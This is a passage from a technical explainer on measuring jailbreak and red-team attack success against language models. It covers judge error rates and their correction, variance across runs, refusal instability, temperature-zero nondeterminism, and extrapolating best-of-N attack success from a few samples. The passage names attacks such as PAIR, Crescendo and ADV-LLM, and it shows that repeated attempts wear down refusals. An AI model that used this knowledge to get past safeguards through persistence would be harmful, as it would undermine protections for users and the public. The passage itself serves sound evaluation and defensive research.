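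$$0.76\times0.5+0.16\times0.5=0.46\qquad\quad 0.90\times0.5+0.30\times0.5=0.60$$

On balance, the judge undercounts successful attacks on the first system and overcounts them on the second. This makes the second system look 14 points less safe, although the two are equally safe.

Judges do make more mistakes on some systems than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack paper in which both judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm, but rarely made such mistakes on other models. The mistakes can also differ between attacks, as the back-translations show.

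A judge's errors matter most when a system is well defended. With a true rate of 1%, a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.02, the measured rate is 2.9%, and about two thirds of the recorded successes are false. The measured rate is too high whenever the true rate a is below FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR). For the second system above, this threshold is 0.75.

### Correcting a measured rate

If the judge's error rates are known, a tester can solve the equation for a:

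$$a=\frac{m-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

For the two systems above, this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60, which both equal 0.5. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to correct estimates of how common a condition is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as judges. To estimate TPR and FPR, the tester needs a calibration set, a sample of responses with both human labels and the judge's verdicts.

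The formula requires the TPR to be higher than the FPR. If they are equal, the judge's verdicts carry no information about the true rate, and the denominator is zero. If they are nearly equal, dividing by their small difference magnifies every other error.

A small calibration set causes a similar problem even with a decent judge. Suppose the tester measured 0.46 on 500 responses, and estimated the first system's TPR and FPR from 50 human-labelled successes and 50 human-labelled failures. The approximate variance in Lee and colleagues' paper is

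$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat a)=\frac{\dfrac{m(1-m)}{n}+(1-a)^2\,\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_0}+a^2\,\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_1}}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}$$

where n is the number of test responses, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of labelled failures and successes. The corrected result is 50% plus or minus 15 points. Without the correction, it would have been 46% plus or minus 4 points, which looks more precise but is centred on the wrong number. An unlimited supply of test responses would only narrow the corrected interval to plus or minus 13 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 human labels.

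*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports such a wide interval, from −15 to +20 points, for a difference estimated with 48 calibration labels on each side of the comparison. Corrected rates can even be impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes a check for recommended items that are outside a catalogue. In one dataset, the estimate of how often the judge was right about such items came from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

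More labels don't help if they come from the wrong responses. The correction works even if successes are more common in the calibration set than in the test, but the TPR and FPR have to be the same in both. Suppose the tester measures both rates on the first system and reuses them for the second. The second system's corrected rate is then (0.60 − 0.16)/0.60, or 0.73, although its true rate is 0.5. The correction has widened the false gap between the systems from 14 points to 23.

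*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this with two models answering biology questions. The judge was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. When the same judge error rates were used to correct both models' scores, the comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends checking the judge separately for each model before sharing any calibration data.

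Red-team tests are especially prone to judge error because attacks change the style of the responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges under these conditions and found that good results on ordinary harmful content do not always carry over to new attacks and models. To correct the table of eight attacks, a tester would need the judge's error rates for each combination of attack and model.

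### False positives over many attempts

A judge's false positives add up over repeated attempts just as real successes do, so the earlier formula applies with FPR in place of p. With an FPR of 2% and 100 independent responses that all fail, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. This would be the measured success rate for a model that never gave a harmful answer. Keeping it below 5% would require an FPR of at most about 1 in 2,000. To show by the rule of three that a judge is this accurate, the judge would have to classify almost 6,000 labelled failures without a mistake.

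Real mistakes are rarely independent. A judge that misreads one strange response to a request may misread similar ones, so its errors would be concentrated in a few goals and the 87% would be too high. Missed successes matter less as attempts increase, because the judge needs to catch only one success per goal. More attempts therefore tend to raise the measured rate. For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating the judge on the whole procedure, including how it selects among responses. Correcting the result of such a test requires error rates per goal, which the rates for single responses don't provide.

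In their repeated-request test, the measured success rate depended heavily on the judge. After 100 attempts, it was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the fine-tuned classifier, 50% by Qwen3 and about 42% by the informal manual review.

The 100% means only that each request got at least one response without a listed refusal phrase. Some of the responses the researchers inspected were incoherent text containing words from the request. Qwen3's 50% is more believable, but false positives accumulating across responses could also explain it. If every response had failed, a false positive rate of 0.7% per response would have produced the same result.

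The manual review makes that explanation unlikely, since its verdicts mostly matched Qwen3's on individual cases. But the review relied on one researcher's subjective judgement, without a formal labelling procedure, so although it supports the claim that repetition gets harmful answers from this model, it doesn't establish the exact rate.

### A separate checklist for each question

One way to reduce judge errors is to specify what a successful answer to each request would contain. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for 200 harmful questions. (Generation Exploitation is by a different Huang.) Each question has an average of 4.3 scoring points, such as an item the answer must name or a step it must explain. The judge checks whether each point is present, and the score is the share of points it finds.

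The comparison of this method with other judges used responses that had failed in recognisable ways. It used general-purpose models to run the instructions from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, so the figures below don't describe HarmBench's own classifier.

| False-positive rate | Only rewords the request | Misunderstands the request | Garbled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal keywords | 88% | 73% | 74% |
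| HarmBench instructions | 64% | 22% | 36% |
| StrongREJECT instructions | 17% | 39% | 11% |
| GuidedBench checklists | 5% | 7% | 4% |

The failures in the first column resemble the back-translation problem, and the judges differ on them much as in Nguyen and colleagues' results. The rates are approximate because another language model sorted the responses into failure types and a few of the supposed failures contained some harmful information.

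The checklists also made the choice of judge model less important. When three models scored the same responses, their scores varied less than a fifth as much, measured by variance, as they did with StrongREJECT. Some of that improvement may come from the scale, because StrongREJECT scores cluster near 0 and 1, which makes any disagreement large. Two experts who labelled 700 sampled cases agreed with each other 93.4% of the time, and with the main judge model 97.1% and 94.9% of the time.

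The best of ten attacks averaged only 29% on GuidedBench's core questions, although success rates above 90% had been reported for some of them elsewhere. The two figures measure different things, because GuidedBench counts an answer with half of its scoring points as half a success, while a yes-or-no judge would count it as one or zero. The checklists of scoring points take expert work to write, and they can score a harmful answer too low if it uses an approach their writers didn't foresee.

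### Tests without human labels

Many companies run red-team tests with automated scanners, which come with their own judges. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) examined Garak, a popular open-source scanner. Most of Garak's judges are fixed rules, such as searches for particular phrases. The researchers ran 25 categories of attack on three models and had a language model, Grok-4.1, also judge the responses. Garak's and Grok's verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 categories, and on more than half in six of them.

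A third model, GPT-5.2, served as the reference for which judge was right. Measured against it, Garak's judges were 72% accurate across the 22 categories and Grok-4.1 was 89% accurate, although Garak's own rules did better in four categories. Replacing the few worst judges raised overall accuracy to 82% and added 15 cents to the cost of each scan. Changing the judge could raise or lower a category's estimated success rate by as much as 33 percentage points.

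These accuracy figures measure agreement with GPT-5.2. The first author labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. If GPT-5.2 is wrong 7% of the time, Grok-4.1's true accuracy could be as low as 82% and that of Garak's judges as high as 79%. Grok-4.1 would still be ahead, but by only three percentage points, and a single annotator's labels contain mistakes too.

Nguyen and colleagues had no independent reference labels. Without them, a tester can't estimate a judge's true or false positive rate, and so can't correct the measured rates. The tester also can't tell whether two judges disagree because one is mistaken or because they define success differently. Agreement between judges is also weak evidence that they are right, because two language models can make the same mistakes, and two judges can report the same rate while counting different responses as successes.

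Disagreement between judges sets a minimum for their error. If two judges are meant to apply the same yes-or-no criterion, exactly one of them is wrong each time they differ. In one Garak category, they differed on 97% of responses, so at least one judge was wrong on at least 48.5% of them. In the translation test, keyword matching and Qwen3 disagreed on at least 140 of the 150 cases. Someone has to read the responses to find out which judge was wrong, and the 31 back-translations settle that for part of one model's results.

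A fuller set of labels would not have been prohibitively expensive. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 on their 1,361 responses, or less than $2 each. At that price, 100 labels for each of the 24 combinations of attack and model would cost about $4,400. Some combinations would still have too few real successes to estimate the TPR. For example, the Qwen3-30B judge found no successes for translation on Qwen3 8B.

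## The same test run again: random variation in models and judges

A language model judge often samples its verdict at random, so it may pass a response on one run and fail the same response on the next. This is one of five reasons why repeating an unchanged test can give a different attack success rate.

| Source of variation | What differs on a rerun |
|---|---|
| The attack's random seed | The attack makes different random choices and produces different prompts for the same goals |
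| The target model's sampling | The same prompt gets a different response |
| The judge's sampling | The same response gets a different verdict |
| Numerical differences | Rounding errors alter the output, even with sampling turned off |
| Changes to a hosted model | The provider alters the model or the software around it without telling the tester |

Repeating the whole test mixes these effects, but testers can use saved files to separate most of them. Judging the saved responses again shows how much the judge varies. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) recommend rerunning an automated judge in this way and calculating the variance over the repeats. Sending the saved attack prompts to the model again adds the variation in the model's responses, and running the attack from scratch adds the effect of the attack's seed.

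### Ten verdicts instead of one

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of Qualcomm, studied how much of the variation comes from the judge. They ran four attacks on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and used two sizes of Llama Guard 3 as judges. They collected up to ten verdicts from the judge and counted an attack as successful only if every verdict was "harmful".

Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one cut the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. The rate for PAIR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The judge's temperature had an even larger effect. At temperature 0, ten verdicts gave exactly the same rates as one. At temperature 1, the ten-verdict rate for Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, was 32% instead of 86%. (The paper's introduction describes this 54-point change as an inflation of the one-verdict rate, but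 its results section reports a fall in the ten-verdict rate.)

With the judge at temperature 0, none of the repeats failed, even though the target model was still sampling at a temperature of 0.5. If each repeat had used a fresh response, some would probably have failed even with a perfectly consistent judge, so the judge must have been scoring one fixed response each time. The figures therefore measure how often the judge gives the same verdict on the same response, although the abstract presents the drop as the effect of requiring an attack prompt to succeed more than once.

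A judge doesn't have to be very erratic to produce a fall from 86% to 32%. If every response that passed at temperature 0 had the same chance q of a harmful verdict at temperature 1, then

$$q^{10}=\frac{0.32}{0.86}\approx 0.37,\qquad q\approx 0.91$$

So a judge that repeats its harmful verdict nine times out of ten is enough.

Monteuuis and colleagues consider the one-verdict rate biased upwards and recommend requiring more than five verdicts, but their own illustration suggests that this makes the success criterion stricter, not necessarily more accurate. In it, the judge always marks seven of ten responses as harmful and marks the other three as harmful half the time. A single run can give anything from 70% to 100%, with an average of 85%. Requiring ten harmful verdicts gives a more stable result, 70% almost every time, but only because the three borderline responses now count as failures.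 Whether that result is more accurate depends on whether those three responses are really harmful.

The stricter rule can also reject clear successes. If a judge correctly labels a response harmful 95% of the time, the response has only a 60% chance of getting that label ten times in a row. A tester who only wants less noise can average the repeated verdicts, which leaves the expected rate at 85%. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 also removes the noise, but then a borderline response gets the same label every time, even if the label is wrong.

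### Fifty trials or five thousand

The paper gives two incompatible figures for its sample size. The main text mentions a "10-prompt evaluation set" to help explain why one result varied by 50 points between seeds. The confidence intervals in the appendix are based on 1,000 prompts with five seeds each, or 5,000 prompt-seed pairs. All the prompts come from a subset of JailbreakBench, whose standard list has only 100 harmful behaviours.

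The headline results almost certainly come from 50 pairs rather than 5,000, and none of the rates quoted in the text requires the larger sample. Ten prompts with five seeds make 50 pairs, so each pair is worth two percentage points. The four rates above (96%, 80%, 86% and 32%) are all multiples of two, as are all but one of the differences that the paper reports. The exception, a 15-point drop, may be a rounded figure. With 5,000 pairs, about half of the rounded percentages should have been odd.

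With 50 pairs, the 95% Wilson interval is 74% to 93% for the rate of 86%, and 21% to 46% for the rate of 32%. Using 5,000 pairs in the formula would make both intervals about ten times too narrow. Even the intervals based on 50 pairs are too narrow, because five runs of the same prompt are not independent. A 12-point drop amounts to six pairs out of 50, which could all come from two prompts.

The fall from 86% to 32% is still too large to dismiss, though requiring more verdicts can only lower a success rate, never raise it. Monteuuis and colleagues found that changing the target model's temperature moved success rates by up to 18 points in no consistent direction, but the ranking of the attacks stayed the same. They conclude that testers can rank attacks safely however many verdicts they require, but ten prompts are too few to establish this for other goals or for attacks with closer success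 rates.

### Why more runs don't replace more prompts

An earlier invented example had 100 prompts: 15 always succeed, 50 succeed 10% of the time, and 35 never succeed. The one-shot rate is 20%. If a tester runs n prompts m times each, the variance of the measured rate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_B^2+\frac{\sigma_W^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term, σ²_B, is the variance in success chance between prompts, which is 0.115 here. The second, σ²_W, is the average variance between runs of the same prompt, which is 0.045. Running each prompt more times shrinks only the second term.

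With one run of each of the 100 prompts, the standard error is 4.0 percentage points. Ten runs per prompt reduce it only to 3.5 points. Treating the 1,000 responses as independent would give 1.3 points, which is far too small. With a budget of 300 responses, running 300 different prompts once each gives a standard error of 2.3 points, compared with 3.6 for running 100 prompts three times each.

A bootstrap that resamples by prompt gives a suitable interval without a formula. The computer draws 100 prompts at random from the original 100, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the runs of each prompt together and calculates the success rate. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the rates form the interval. Resampling individual responses instead would again make the result look more precise than it is. To compare two systems on the same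 prompts, the tester also keeps both systems' results for each prompt together. Resampling can't fix a test with only ten prompts, which are too few to represent a wider population.

The alternative is a regression that gives each prompt its own level of difficulty, as in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026). In its simplest form, with p_i as the chance of success for prompt i,

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}=\mu+u_i,\qquad u_i\sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

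Here μ is the overall level and u_i is the prompt's deviation from it. NIST fitted regressions of this family to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. It found that these regressions quantify uncertainty more efficiently than methods without a regression, and they also estimate each item's difficulty.

### Any of K, or all of K

Repeated runs also allow different success rules. Success within K attempts requires at least one success, while the rule that Monteuuis and colleagues applied to verdicts requires K out of K. For an attack that works half the time, independently on each of ten attempts, the two rules give

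$$1-0.5^{10}\approx 99.9\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5^{10}\approx 0.1\%$$

The 99.9% describes the risk from a persistent attacker, who needs only one success. The 0.1% is useful for judging whether an attack works dependably, for example whether engineers could save it as a test that triggers the flaw on every run. It would be badly misleading as a measure of safety, because a model that gives a harmful answer to half of all requests would appear almost perfectly secure.

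In the example with 100 prompts, about 48% succeed in at least one of ten attempts and 15% succeed in all ten. The second rate stays the same however many attempts the tester adds, because it is the share of prompts that always succeed.

### Refusals that change between runs

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026; first released December 2025) measured how often a model's decision to refuse or comply with the same harmful request changes between runs. Each of four open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, answered 876 requests from two standard collections, with no attack added. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku, acting as judge, labelled all 70,080 responses as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

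A prompt "flips" if its responses don't all get the same label. Over five runs at temperature 0, an average of 7.8% of prompts flipped, with the four models ranging from 4.9% to 12.0%. The average was 19.4% at temperature 1 and 24.9% over all 20 runs. Adding runs can raise a flip rate but never lower it, so flip rates from tests with different numbers of runs are not comparable.

Many flips involve only a partial answer. The 24.9% falls to 11.4% if partial compliance counts as refusal, and to 17.8% if it counts as compliance. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable category and those about self-harm the most stable.

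Some of the flips come from the judge, which ran at its provider's default temperature of 1. Larsen found that even when a prompt's five responses at temperature 0 were exactly the same, the judge gave mixed labels for nine of 154 such prompts on Qwen 2.5 7B and one of 643 on Llama 3.1 8B. At least nine of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge. If the judge were equally inconsistent on the other prompts, it could account for about 51 of the 81, although prompts with identical responses may not be typical.

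### Are three samples enough?

Larsen also calculated how often a single run agrees with the majority label over repeated runs, using Llama 3.1 8B and a second judge at temperature 0. Agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0, 90.3% at temperature 1, and 92.5% when the runs came from all four temperatures. Using three samples instead of one raised the last figure to 95.1%. These percentages are slightly too high because the samples also count towards the majority label.

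The study's conclusion recommends at least three samples per prompt. The abstract of the revised version, from October 2026, is more cautious. It recommends one sample at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when pooling temperatures.

Sampling three responses is a reasonable way to find a model's usual behavior, but red-team testers often want to find rare failures. If a model complies with a request once in 20 responses, the majority label is "refusal", and a test that misses every compliance still matches that label. The table below shows how little testers can learn about rare failures from three samples, assuming the responses are independent.

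| Chance of failure per response | At least one failure in three samples | Majority of three samples fails | Samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 10% | 14 |
| 5% | 14% | 0.7% | 59 |
| 1% | 3% | 0.03% | 299 |

A majority vote makes the problem worse because it discards most of the few failures that appear. But one sample per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the average one-shot rate over many prompts, and adding prompts usually improves that estimate more than adding samples per prompt.

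Larsen's data show why occasional failures matter. For 454 combinations of prompt and model, at least one of the 20 responses complied fully, and the median expected number of requests an attacker would need was two. The 454 leave out most of the rarest failures, because a prompt that succeeds 1% of the time has an 82% chance of producing no success in 20 runs.

### Why temperature zero still varies

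The same prompt can produce different text even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). In Larsen's test, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, 2025) traces the problem to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when added to such a large number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

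The same prompt can produce different responses because servers process several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. The tester can't control how many other people are using the server. Splitting the sums differently can cause tiny rounding differences, and if two tokens are almost equally likely, such a difference can change which one the model picks. The rest of the response then continues from a different word. A common explanation is that a chip's cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, but Horace He and colleagues found that this doesn't cause the variation when a model generates text, since identical batches of requests give identical results.

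In their demonstration, a large Qwen3 model answered the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new calculations were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42 seconds with the faster of two new versions.

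Users of a commercial service usually can't make such changes. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature 0, and found exact-match rates of 98.5% for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

Changes in a response's wording often leave the verdict unchanged. On Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0, more than 80% of prompts gave varying text, but the verdict flipped for only 9.2%. Temperature 0 is therefore still useful for reducing variation. However, if the product runs at a higher temperature, testing at temperature 0 doesn't measure the one-shot rate in use.

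### What a rerun needs

Hosted models can change over time, which repeated runs on one afternoon can't detect because every run uses the same version. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, lists several ways a provider may serve a degraded model, including software bugs, configuration changes and storing the model's numbers at lower precision. It recommends checking a small set of results against published scores. A red-team tester could also resend a fixed set of prompts on different days and look for a shift in the results larger than the usual variation.

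The testing software also affects scores. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites two published scores for LLaMA 65B on the same knowledge benchmark, 63.7 and 48.8. They differed because the test was run with different software.

The Network's guidance excludes red-team testing, but most of its advice on logging carries over. Combined with the sources of variation above, it suggests that testers should keep:

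- the model version, provider, date, system instructions and active safeguards
- the temperature and other sampling settings of both the target model and the judge
- the attack's random seed, its stopping rule, and every prompt and response, including failures
- the judge's version and instructions, and each separate verdict
- the version of the test code, and the rule for combining verdicts and attempts into a success

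A setting left at its default still needs to be recorded, because the provider may change the default. Batzner and colleagues' shared format for test results marks unknown settings as missing instead of assuming a value. It can also store the output for each test item, which allows resampling by prompt.

According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST's draft guide distinguishes variation in a model's responses from variation in the choice of test items, but treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers run each task five times and want repeated runs to be a basic requirement.

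Complete logs of a red-team test contain working attacks and harmful answers, so testers can't simply publish them. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* includes what evaluators should share among its unresolved questions. Publishing the settings and the verdicts for each goal would let readers recalculate the intervals by prompt without seeing any attack text, but they would still need the responses to check the judge.

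## Estimating success after many attempts from a few samples

A red-team test can usually make only tens of attempts per goal, or perhaps a hundred, while a persistent attacker can automate thousands. The formula for repeated attempts can predict the attacker's success from the test only if the tester knows each goal's chance of success per attempt. Fifty attempts are too few to establish this, because a goal with a chance of one in 1,000 would show no successes 95% of the time.

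*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the results from all the goals together to estimate how the chances of success are distributed across goals, rather than trying to measure each goal precisely. It then calculates what that distribution implies for many more attempts.

### A different chance for each goal

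Let θ be the chance that one attempt at a goal succeeds. Feng and colleagues assume that θ stays the same for every attempt at a goal, and that it varies between goals according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. Its parameters a and b determine its mean, a/(a + b), and its shape. If a is below 1, many goals have a chance close to zero. The density is

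$$f(\theta)=\frac{\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}}{B(a,b)},\qquad B(a,b)=\int_0^1\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}\,d\theta$$

where dividing by B(a, b) makes the total probability 1.

All N attempts at a goal fail with probability (1 − θ)^N. The average of this over all goals is

$$\int_0^1(1-\theta)^N f(\theta)\,d\theta=\frac{1}{B(a,b)}\int_0^1\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b+N-1}\,d\theta=\frac{B(a,b+N)}{B(a,b)}$$

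The second integral is the definition of B again, with b + N in place of b. The expected share of goals with at least one success is therefore

$$\Pr(\text{success within }N)=1-\frac{B(a,b+N)}{B(a,b)}$$

Suppose the average one-shot success rate across goals is 10%. If every goal has that same chance, at least one of 100 attempts succeeds for more than 99.99% of goals. If the chances instead follow a Beta(0.5, 4.5) distribution, which also has a mean of 10%, at least one attempt succeeds for only about 80% of goals.

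The fraction in the formula is also a product of N simple terms, which helps to explain the gap:

$$\frac{B(a,b+N)}{B(a,b)}=\frac{b}{a+b}\times\frac{b+1}{a+b+1}\times\cdots\times\frac{b+N-1}{a+b+N-1}$$

If success rates per attempt vary across goals as Beta(0.5, 4.5), the first attempt fails for 4.5/5, or 90%, of goals. The second fails for 5.5/6, or 92%, of the goals that remain, and the 101st fails for 99.5% of those still left. The failure rate rises because most of the easy goals have already been achieved and dropped out, even though no goal has become harder.

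### Why the hardest goals matter most

When N is large, the share of goals still without a success is roughly

$$\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,N^{-a}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The parameter b affects only the constant in front, so a alone determines how fast the remaining share shrinks. With a = 0.5, halving it takes four times as many attempts. With a = 0.16, it takes about 76 times as many.

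A goal is likely to remain unachieved after N attempts only if its chance of success per attempt is below about 1/N. If these chances follow a Beta(a, b) distribution, the share of goals with a chance below x is proportional to x^a when x is near zero. Under Beta(0.5, 4.5), about 7.4% of goals have a chance below one in 1,000, and 6.5% remain unachieved after 1,000 attempts.

Two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini had very different values of a. ADV-LLM, a model trained to write additions to harmful prompts, had a fitted value of 0.16, compared with 0.37 for text augmentation, which randomly alters letters and capitals. The fitted distributions imply one-shot rates of about 27% for ADV-LLM and 15% for text augmentation. But ten times as many attempts removes only 31% of the remaining goals for ADV-LLM, and 57% for text augmentation. Text augmentation was ahead by the 15th attempt, and after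 1,000 attempts it had succeeded for 92.6% of goals, compared with 75.2%. (One sentence in the paper associates a small a with fast growth, which is the reverse of what its formula gives.)

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

To test their predictions, Feng and colleagues needed to know the true rates, so they made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, for each of 12 combinations of attack, target model and judge. The third attack was Jailbreak-R1, a model that rewrites prompts, and the second target was Llama 3.1 8B. The judges were HarmBench's classifier and GPT-4.1-mini with written instructions. They then drew 100 of the 10,000 results for each request, as if a tester could make only that many attempts, and used them to predict the success rate within 1,000 attempts.

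They fitted a and b by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed numbers of successes most probable. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier method, in which researchers grouped the problems' observed success rates into bins and fitted a Beta distribution to the bins. It also extends that method to larger numbers of attempts. Feng and colleagues prefer to model the counts directly, because a rate based on a few attempts is noisy and a fit to the rates ignores that noise.

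Their best predictor starts from R, the success rate measured within n attempts, and uses only a to extend it:

$$\text{predicted rate within }N=1-(1-R)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}$$

For text augmentation on GPT-4.1-mini, about 77% of goals had a success within 100 attempts, according to HarmBench's classifier. Multiplying the remaining 23% by 0.1^0.37 gives about 10%, so the predicted success rate within 1,000 attempts is about 90%. The actual rate was 92.6%.

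Across the 12 combinations, the Beta model's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline that put each goal's observed rate into the fixed-chance formula. This baseline is weak because it gives a goal with no successes in 100 attempts a zero chance of success within 1,000, and a goal with at least one success a near-certain one. In effect, it predicts no change after the 100th attempt, so its error is almost exactly the average rise in success rate between 100 and 1,000 attempts. The Beta model predicted most of that rise.

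Each error compares the true value with the average of five predictions, so a tester who makes only one prediction should expect a slightly larger error. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, which is more dangerous in a safety test than predicting too high. The largest error was 6 points. Predictions of how many attempts an attacker would need to reach 95% of goals were less accurate. In three published examples, the predictions based on 200 attempts per goal were 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

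Changing the judge made a bigger difference than the extrapolation did. For the same attack and target, the two judges' rates after 1,000 attempts differed by 4.1 percentage points on average and by 9.6 at most. Since false successes accumulate over many attempts, some of the rates close to 100% may be too high.

The published confidence interval for the prediction accounts for error in a but not in R, so it is too narrow if the tester wants to generalise to new goals. With 159 goals and an R of 77%, sampling error in R alone adds about 3 percentage points either way to the prediction for 1,000 attempts. Adding goals again helps more than adding attempts at each goal. In simulations with a total of 10,000 attempts, the estimate of a was most stable with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 goals.

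### Goals with no observed success

A Beta distribution gives every goal a chance of success above zero, so every goal would succeed with enough attempts. But a filter may block some requests every time. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of goals has a chance of exactly zero and the chances for the rest follow a Beta distribution. The success rate then levels off at 1 − π.

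It is hard to tell from a small test whether such goals exist. The table below compares two invented populations with the same one-shot rate.

| Attempts per goal | All goals follow Beta(0.5, 4.5) | 85% follow Beta(1, 7.5), 15% never succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 45% | 49% |
| 100 | 80% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 85% |

With 100 goals, the sampling error of a rate near 80% is about 8 points either way, so the rates up to 100 attempts aren't enough to tell the two populations apart. After 10,000 attempts, 2% of the goals in one population are still unachieved, compared with 15% in the other.

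Ordinary bootstrapping doesn't capture the uncertainty about a goal with no observed successes. If all 100 attempts at the goal failed, every resample also contains 100 failures, so the bootstrap estimates a success rate of zero with no uncertainty. Resampling whole goals has the same defect, because it never produces a success that didn't occur in the test. The rule of three puts the upper limit for such a goal at 3% per attempt, and at that rate at least one of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The goal's own results therefore can't rule out either complete safety or a near-certain bypass within 1,000 attempts.

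A fitted distribution gives an answer that depends on its assumed shape. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026), a study of language models solving mathematics problems, uses the standard update for one problem, in which Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + u, b + m − u) after u successes in m attempts. In the first population above, the success rate of a goal that failed in all 100 attempts follows Beta(0.5, 104.5), and the goal has a 69% chance of at least one success in the next 1,000 attempts. In the second, the chance is 26%, because the goal probably belongs to the group that never succeeds.

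The prompt-injection rates that The Decoder reported for Claude Opus 4.5 suggest that this matters for real systems. A Beta distribution matched to the rates for one and ten attempts predicts 85% for 100 attempts, which is closer to the measured 63% than the fixed-chance formula's 99% but still much too high. A cruder model fits all three measured rates. It assumes that attacks never succeed in 37% of cases and have a 7.5% chance per attempt in the rest, which gives 4.7%, 34% and 63% for 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Three rates are too few to establish that the 37% were impossible to break, since the attacks may have been too alike. But a tester who stopped at ten attempts would have seen no sign of the plateau.

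The shape of the Beta distribution can be wrong in other ways. In Feng and colleagues' tests of fit, nine of the 12 combinations passed, one was borderline and two failed. They attribute the problems partly to an unusually large number of goals with chances of success near 0 or 1. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses a weighted mixture of several Beta distributions, which can represent separate groups of easy and hard goals. Even a mixture's estimates for goals that never succeeded depend on its assumptions.

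### Forecasting the most dangerous query

A company with a large user base receives many different queries, and a single harmful answer may be enough to do damage, so the company needs to know about the few queries most likely to produce one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this upper tail of the distribution.

They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behavior. If n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ each get one response, the chance of at least one harmful response is

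$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

This can be high even if no single query works often.

In most of their tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful output from the probabilities the model assigns to each token. This partly avoids the problem of unseen successes, because the calculation can detect a one-in-a-million chance without a million samples. But it ignores all other wordings of the same harmful answer.

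The forecasting method converts each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and keeps the ten highest scores in the test. It then fits a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and extends the line to rarer queries. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples.

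Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The size of the exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. A straight line implies that it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.25 at 10,000 queries and 1.69 at 100,000. The highest elicitation probability among 100,000 queries should then be about 10⁻¹·⁶⁹, or 2%.

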